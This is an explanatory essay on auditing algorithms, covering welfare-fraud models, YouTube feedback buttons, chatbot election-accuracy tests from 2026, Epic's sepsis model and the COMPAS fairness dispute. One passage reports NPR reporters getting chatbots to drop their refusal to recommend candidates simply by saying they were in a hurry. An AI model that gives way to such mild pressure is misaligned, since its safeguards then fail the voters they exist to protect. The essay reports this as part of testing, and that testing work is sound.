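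For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) bought adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn for pairs of real jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where nearly all the drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more than half are women. The adverts in each pair targeted the same audience, had the same budget and ran at the same time. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart advert, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Because the jobs needed the same qualifications, Facebook could not explain the difference by saying that one sex was better qualified.

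The researchers could see who received the adverts but not why, and a handful of campaigns is weak evidence about adverts in general. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts, Facebook's owner, Meta, has since built a system to even out who sees them, and it said it would extend the system to job adverts.

When a product shows each user something different, auditors create test accounts, give each one a location or a set of interests, and record what it receives. A program can run hundreds of these accounts. However, they only imitate people, and many platforms forbid them, so using them carries legal risks.

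### Data that users donate

Real users can provide a record of what a product showed them, which test accounts cannot. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension that logged the videos YouTube recommended to them. The foundation wanted to know whether YouTube's feedback buttons, such as "Dislike" and "Not interested", got rid of unwanted recommendations.

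Mozilla's extension added its own button for rejecting a YouTube video. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group. In a comparison group, it sent none. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Research assistants judged the similarity of tens of thousands of pairs of videos, and software trained on their judgements rated the rest. The 22,722 participants contributed data on more than 567 million recommendations.

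Compared with sending no feedback, "Dislike" prevented 12% of the unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%. "Don't recommend channel" did best, at 43%. Because the volunteers were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that the buttons had little effect for them. But they had all chosen to install a Mozilla extension on a computer, so they may not resemble people who watch on a phone.

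YouTube disputed the interpretation of the numbers, saying the buttons were never meant to block a whole topic because that could trap viewers in an echo chamber. That is a fair account of the design, but a viewer who presses "Not interested" may reasonably expect more than an 11% reduction.

### Records requests and the Rotterdam model

Public bodies often have to release documents on request, and occasionally these include the system itself. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, first developed by the consultancy Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Reporters from the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked public bodies across Europe about such systems, and most would not release their code. The reporters obtained Rotterdam's model, along with its code and training data. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED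 published the results as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including the length of past relationships, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' personal impressions. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Because the reporters had the model on their own computers, they could run unlimited paired tests, in which they invented a welfare recipient, changed one characteristic and saw how far the score moved. The model gave higher risk scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch. Access to the code also let the reporters see which pieces of information raised a score.

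The higher scores alone do not show that the model was wrong about these groups. To check that, the reporters would have needed to know how many people in each group had actually broken the rules. They could not learn this from the training data, which covered only people Rotterdam had already chosen to investigate. If officials had investigated single mothers more closely in the past, the records would contain more violations by single mothers. The same flaw undermines the model, since the city had no better information when training it.

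The investigation also came too late to help the people the model had flagged, because Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021 after criticism from the city's own auditors. But the investigation gave other cities an unusually detailed warning. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model of its own and let reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw follow the work. Its developers corrected a bias against people with a migrant background. In a live trial, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

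### Auditing the training data

Auditors can sometimes examine a model's training data without testing the model. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers had used for over a decade to train and compare image software. Its creators had taken a long list of nouns from a dictionary database and downloaded pictures for each one. Prabhu and Birhane searched the list and found racist and misogynist slurs, each with its own set of photographs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the collection that summer. The creators said the pictures were too numerous and too small to check by hand.

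Checking a dataset is harder when looking at its images could be a crime. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, and developers used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Stanford researcher Thiel (2023) describes searching the list for child sexual abuse material. He used the list's own safety ratings to choose suspicious links, then sent them to a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so he did not have to open them. He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. LAION took the list down and in 2024 published a version without 2,236 of the links.

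Thiel's count is a minimum, because fingerprints match only images that the authorities already know about and many of the links had stopped working. This kind of audit also does not show how training on such images affects a model.

The bigger limitation is that auditors need the data, and most companies do not publish theirs. Birhane and colleagues point out that many auditors therefore study open datasets and try to generalise to the industry. This is reasonable for a model trained on LAION-5B, which is open, but it is a guess for a model such as MAI-Image, whose maker publishes only a summary of its data.

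### Asking the people affected

All these methods assume the auditor already knows what to look for. Interviews and workshops can help auditors find out. Birhane and colleagues use the term "ecosystem" audits for studies that look beyond the software to the people and institutions around it. Their example is *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown and colleagues, 2019), about software that helps American child-welfare agencies decide which families to investigate.

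Brown and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families who had dealt with these agencies, agency staff and other service providers. Many participants were uneasy about the software, largely because they already distrusted the agencies. A statistical audit would not have detected this distrust, and more accurate software would not fix it. The workshops also gave the researchers ideas for explaining the software better.

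Such a study cannot estimate an error rate, and 83 volunteers do not represent everyone the agencies deal with. Two of the five authors had also helped build a similar tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. This gave them detailed knowledge of the software, but it may also have made them more likely to ask how to make people comfortable with it than whether agencies should use it.

### A disputed test of chatbots

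Companies often respond to an unwelcome result by criticising the method. A good recent example comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test what seven AI products told voters. The products included ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The testers asked common questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), which was written by the non-profit's founder.

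In a sample of the October answers, 13.9% of those about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, for example. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

These rates come from a sample whose size Gardner does not give, so the total of 151,872 does not make them precise. If the sample contained 100 of Claude's voting answers, the true rate could plausibly lie between 24% and 43%. That would still be enough answers to distinguish Claude from ChatGPT.

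### The wrong interface

Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their work through an API, an interface that lets other software send questions directly to a model, whereas members of the public use an app or a website. Its spokesman told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate internal check and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange.

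The objection is serious. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) raised it about their own work in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* before Anthropic did. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, they put voting questions to six models in June 2026, five of them through APIs. They warned that an API may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer products. Claude also did fairly badly in their test, where 64% of its English answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete. But because both studies relied at least partly on the API, they can't fully confirm each other's findings about what voters saw.

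However, Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been missing. It said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website, so the two versions probably do differ, but the update concerned requests for advice on whom to vote for. Claude's errors included giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a safeguard against recommending candidates would not obviously fix those dates.

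The testers' internal check would settle the matter if it was large enough. If Claude answered a third of voting questions wrongly through the API and a sixth wrongly on the website, the testers would need about 100 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the website's error rate was a quarter, they would need about 460 from each. A check on a few dozen answers could make the two look "comparable" when they were not. Anthropic is better placed to run the comparison because it has both versions and does not have to pay for queries. Publishing the results would be a stronger reply than raising the possibility that the two differ.

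The same argument arose during the 2024 election. A group of testers put voters' questions to several models through developer interfaces, and experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Llama 2, Meta's model, produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message through a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text". According to the testers' account in the Las Vegas Sun, Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. When the testers later repeated some of the questions, Claude and Llama 2 gave fuller answers about voter identification in North Carolina, but four of the five models still failed to mention that Nevada allows people to register on election day, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. Meta repeated its objection.

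Testers can avoid the problem by using the consumer product, but this is slow and creates other problems. Meta offered no comparable API for its newer model, Muse Spark, so de la Fuente and colleagues created fresh accounts, used software to make them appear to be in the right state, and typed in all 400 questions by hand. They reset the chatbot's memory after each question but could not be sure the reset worked. They concluded that Meta's results were not directly comparable with the others.

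Results from an API are still useful if the tester describes them accurately. Other companies build products on APIs, and their customers may get answers without the safeguards that the developer uses on its own website.

### Systems that keep changing

A chatbot may have changed by the time people read about a test of it. When NPR asked for comment, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Even if the current product is better, that would not cast doubt on the October results.

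Answers also vary between attempts because chatbots choose their words partly at random. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and advised readers to treat the differences between models as indicative. Each model answered 150 ordinary voting questions in English, which is plenty to show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (89% of answers accurate and complete) did better than Claude (64%), but too few to rank it above Gemini (84%). Detecting a five-point gap would take about 730 answers from each model.

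The web pages a chatbot searches change even if its model stays the same. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing survey results that had already appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). A chatbot that repeated the figures in September was passing on what major poll trackers had published, but an auditor marking the same answer in November would call it false.

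Repeating the test is the best remedy. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers put about 12,000 questions to models almost every day during the campaign. They collected over 16 million answers and found that these shifted as the election approached. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that someone should run such a study at every future election. Few outsiders can afford that many queries. A cheaper precaution is to record the version and date and keep every answer, so that a company can check a result after it has replaced the model. When the group Forum AI criticised Claude's answers, Anthropic asked for the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). De la Fuente and colleagues offer their data to researchers on request.

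### Questions that users do not ask

NPR reporters also posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were "in a hurry", and after two or three messages every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, but none gave one to the independent.

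OpenAI complained that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week of September.

NPR's test supports the claim that chatbots' refusals to recommend candidates give way under very mild pressure, such as a user saying "I'm in a hurry." One success is enough to show that, and Microsoft's own testers used far more contrived prompts on MAI-Image for the same reason. Both replies would be good answers to the broader claim that chatbots often recommend candidates. Anthropic's figure is useful, but only Anthropic could have produced it, and one conversation in ten thousand can still involve many people.

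The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on the questions it uses. Dewey Digital's autocomplete questions are ones that people type into a search box, but people may give a chatbot more detail. The project also tested attacks on candidates, but only on Democrats, so those results cannot show whether the products treat the parties alike. De la Fuente and colleagues checked their questions with current and former election officials. They chose ten states partly because the voting rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely, and they warn against reading their results as a national average.

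Neither team included any user history with its questions, whereas a real user may already have told the chatbot a good deal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how much difference this makes. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that answers vary from user to user but that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

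### What counts as a wrong answer

Headline figures from these tests are hard to compare because each team counts errors differently. De la Fuente and colleagues found fault with 29% of the English answers to ordinary voting questions. More than half of the faulted answers were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Of all the answers, 12% were outdated or false, close to Dewey Digital's 13.9%, although the two teams tested different products on different questions.

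Forum AI reported a much higher failure rate of 90% on election questions, but a chatbot's answer could fail for inaccuracy, bias or its choice of sources. About 36% of answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center tested where chatbots sent people for information, so a chatbot could fail even if it gave the right deadline. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI pointed voters to authoritative sources less than half the time.

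## The standards by which each side judges a system

The teams that tested chatbots before the midterms counted errors differently, but they all wanted to know whether voters got good answers. Evaluators of other systems often disagree about what to ask. They may ask whether a system works, treats groups unequally, is lawful, or should exist at all. A system can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, HireVue's software could pass men and women at nearly the same rate and still be bad at finding good workers.

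### Who asks which question

Responsible-AI programmes mostly assess whether a product works and is lawful, and many also check for unequal treatment. It is harder for reviewers to judge whether a product should exist when their employer has already paid to develop it.

Company standards range from broad principles such as fairness to exact release thresholds, like HireVue's limit on gaps in pass rates. Developers of the most capable models also set catastrophic-risk levels, which link the precautions a model needs to the damage it could do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before releasing a High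 model and while developing a Critical one. The levels cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, so a model could give men better career advice than women and still fall below both levels.

Frontier-model testers such as METR and Irregular look for similar dangers. A high score on their tests can be a reason to delay a chatbot's release, for example if it shows that the chatbot is good at breaking into computers. A hospital, by contrast, wants its software to score well at spotting illness.

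Academics have put much of their effort into unequal treatment, which outsiders can study without knowing how a system works, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

Campaigners more often ask whether a system is lawful or should exist. French campaigners are suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm they say discriminates against poor and disabled people, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site. Amnesty International argues that governments should not use AI at all for decisions such as who gets welfare.

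Complying with the law can show very little about how well a system works. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to get a bias audit of their AI hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, so a tool that picked candidates at random would do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

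### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's health system also had a licence, but Healthcare Innovation reported that nobody independent had checked the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the health system's committee on machine learning, decided to investigate.

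In June 2021, Singh and colleagues published a study comparing the scores from about 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to the patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The researchers' main measure was the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With the alert threshold at a level Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed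 sepsis.

Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspects, which is of little use.

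According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model and had chosen a threshold that suited a rapid response team but was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC, which is calculated from the scores themselves. Hospitals could not have tuned the scores much either, because the original model used fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

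Epic also pointed to 183 patients flagged by the model who had not received antibiotics promptly, and said the hospital might otherwise have missed them. Going by the study's figures, about 870 patients with sepsis had not received them promptly, so the model found roughly a fifth of the people it could have helped most. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each of these patients.

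Even a poor predictor may do some good if its alerts make staff take another look at a patient. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, in South Carolina, that associated Epic's system with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients. Later in 2021, researchers at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, also reported benefits from sepsis warnings, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Patients care more about deaths and other outcomes than about an AUC, and Singh's study did not measure those outcomes.

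In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. It also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of organ damage. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun this work in February 2021. Singh's study came out four months later, so its publication did not prompt the redesign, though it may have influenced it.

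Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original model ran in the background at the same hospitals and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Insiders and outsiders now agree partly because they use the same definition of sepsis, but the new model is also clearly better. TechTarget reported that Epic has since cited the study in its defence.

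False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if a doctor orders tests and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests this effect was small.

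In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### The COMPAS dispute

Disputes about unequal treatment are harder to settle than disputes about accuracy, because the two sides can agree on every number and still draw different conclusions. The best-known case is COMPAS, the score ProPublica examined in its investigation of American courts. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

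ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

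| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants.

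Northpointe instead compared reoffending rates among defendants with higher-risk scores. The rates were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. COMPAS therefore passed the test that the company argued was the right one for fairness.

### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. The argument needs four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

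- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend. This was Northpointe's measure.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a higher-risk label.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The score correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of them higher risk, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct labels. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong higher-risk labels for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly labelled higher risk. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

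FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
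| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The higher-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. Wrongly labelling 280 people in group B instead of 120 would equalise the false positive rates, but then only 180 of that group's 460 higher-risk labels would be correct, or 39%, compared with 60% in group A.

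If two groups have different base rates, their positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate (FNR) cannot all be equal unless the score never wrongly labels anyone higher risk. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the white base rate had also been 51%, and the PPV and FNR for white defendants had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. Northpointe could not have removed the whole gap without making the label less consistent across groups or changing the share of reoffenders it caught in each group.

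Which measure matters more depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which they get a fixed harsher penalty. If that penalty were 30 extra days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend on average about six days longer in jail than white defendants. If a high score instead led to a place on a support programme, a false positive would do much less harm.

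Broward County used the scores to decide whom to detain, so ProPublica was right to worry about false positives. Northpointe's measure matters too, because a label that meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and a 39% chance for another would mislead a judge.

Both sides also relied on arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so are some of the labels that appear correct. A mistake in ProPublica's dataset also inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake affects the positive predictive value but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

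The argument about fairness drew attention away from whether COMPAS worked. ProPublica found that it ranked a pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time. Northpointe's own study found 68% and cited 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department started designing Smart Check, a model it later abandoned, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. Caseworkers did this job. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of real errors.

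Amsterdam officials knew that a national algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and that Rotterdam's welfare model had given higher risk scores to women and parents. The city therefore followed the usual advice on responsible AI. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age. They consulted academics, data-protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte, and tested for bias before using the model on anyone. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

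The city still had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several, using the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
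| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, 1 − PPV, which corresponds to Northpointe's test. The figures imply that, in the investigators' judgement, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. With base rates that far apart, Chouldechova's identity means that no model can perform equally well for both groups on every measure.

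The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By this standard the first model was clearly biased, because it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

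The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly eliminated the gap they were targeting. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and parents fared even worse relative to other applicants.

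In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. It thinks the city should have set a higher threshold to correct for this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, close to the first version's rates, a reliable test would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women. Privacy law also kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the reporters'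 tests on its own computers, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Whether to build it at all

Amsterdam showed its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, in the autumn of 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Henk Kroon, who works for a welfare recipients' union, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone tried to correct a mistake.

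Amsterdam went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said there had been too much emotion in the council for it ever to agree. It is reasonable to ask whether a small amount of fraud justifies scoring everyone who applies, although the 3% figure understates the number of applications the model was looking for, since it was also meant to find serious errors. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems, which Amsterdam did, but without giving them the power to refuse.

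In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

People who worked on Smart Check still defend parts of it. De Koning wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

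Berkers has a point about the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on their biases and has postponed it several times. But the model would have failed even if the city had held it to the same standard as people, because it flagged more applicants and was no better at finding errors.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no correction could have saved the project. He argued that fixing the bias against migrants could leave a bias against migrant women, and fixing that could leave one against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He also objected to using data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. Smart Check assessed applications already submitted, so it was not strictly predicting behaviour. However, it judged applicants partly by what had happened to others with similar records, and a more accurate model would do the same.

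Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the city's many checks had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling welfare applicants is acceptable at all. Councillors first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, told Cursor for *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that she found it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud, and that preventing fraud might be better. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not claimed it.

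### Whose values the standards reflect

Amsterdam's officials chose the definition of fairness, but the people they would have investigated wanted to discuss something else. Jakesch and colleagues looked for a similar divide between the AI industry and the public in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). They asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners how important they considered values such as fairness.

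The practitioners rated responsible-AI values less important than the public did, and prioritised different ones. Women and Black respondents rated the values more important than other groups did. Unexpectedly, liberal-leaning respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness, but respondents who reported having experienced discrimination were not.

These results are a reason to doubt that a company's staff can guess what the public would want from a product. But the survey was taken before ChatGPT was released, and practitioners' views may have changed since. A survey about general values is also an imperfect guide to whether people will accept a particular system. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam, for example, had to judge one that could lead to an investigator visiting their home.

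## What developers and outsiders report about the same AI models

A company that releases a large AI model usually publishes a report on how it tested the model, and academics then run and publish their own tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared the two bodies of work on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and energy use. They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources, developers wrote 17, and the other 20 were developers' comparisons of their own models with rivals' models.

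Sixteen volunteers scored how much detail each source gave about each impact:

- **0:** nothing.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "We check for X".
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, but little about the method.
- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

A developer could get 1 point for energy and money by giving details that would let a reader estimate the amount used, such as the type of chip and how long it ran. Pairs of volunteers scored 390 items independently and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

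Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The developers' figure includes reports they published after release; their release reports alone averaged about 0.56. The gap was still large on six of the seven topics in a statistical model that controlled for year, country and type of organisation. The seventh topic, the labour of people who label data and moderate content, had no outside work to compare.

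### Why the gap is so wide

The scale measures how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test can score 3 if it is fully described, while a careful internal test can score 1 if the company mentions it in only a sentence. Microsoft, for example, gave no failure rate for MAI-Image, so its account would probably not score 3 even if the testing was thorough.

The comparison also selected and scored the two sides differently. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for words such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon", so every paper they found dealt with at least one of the seven topics. They kept only peer-reviewed papers, which normally have to explain their methods. They gave a developer's report, which covers the whole model, a zero for every topic it left out, but they gave outsiders no zeros for topics they didn't cover.

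The published totals are detailed enough to separate silence from vagueness:

| Kind of impact | Release reports that address it | Average score of those reports | Number of outside scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 41% | 1.6 | 154 |
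| Privacy | 17% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 1.5 | 0 |

Developers scored about 1.7 on average for the topics they addressed at release. Leaving out the topics they did not address, which scored zero, therefore removes about half of the gap with outsiders. The outside average is also unevenly weighted, because half of the scores concern sensitive content and a study that tested a dozen models was counted a dozen times.

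The zeros still show a gap in what developers report. Customers often rely on the release report when choosing a model, and two-thirds of the time it contains nothing on a given topic. Some results are published too late to help them choose. For example, OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it.

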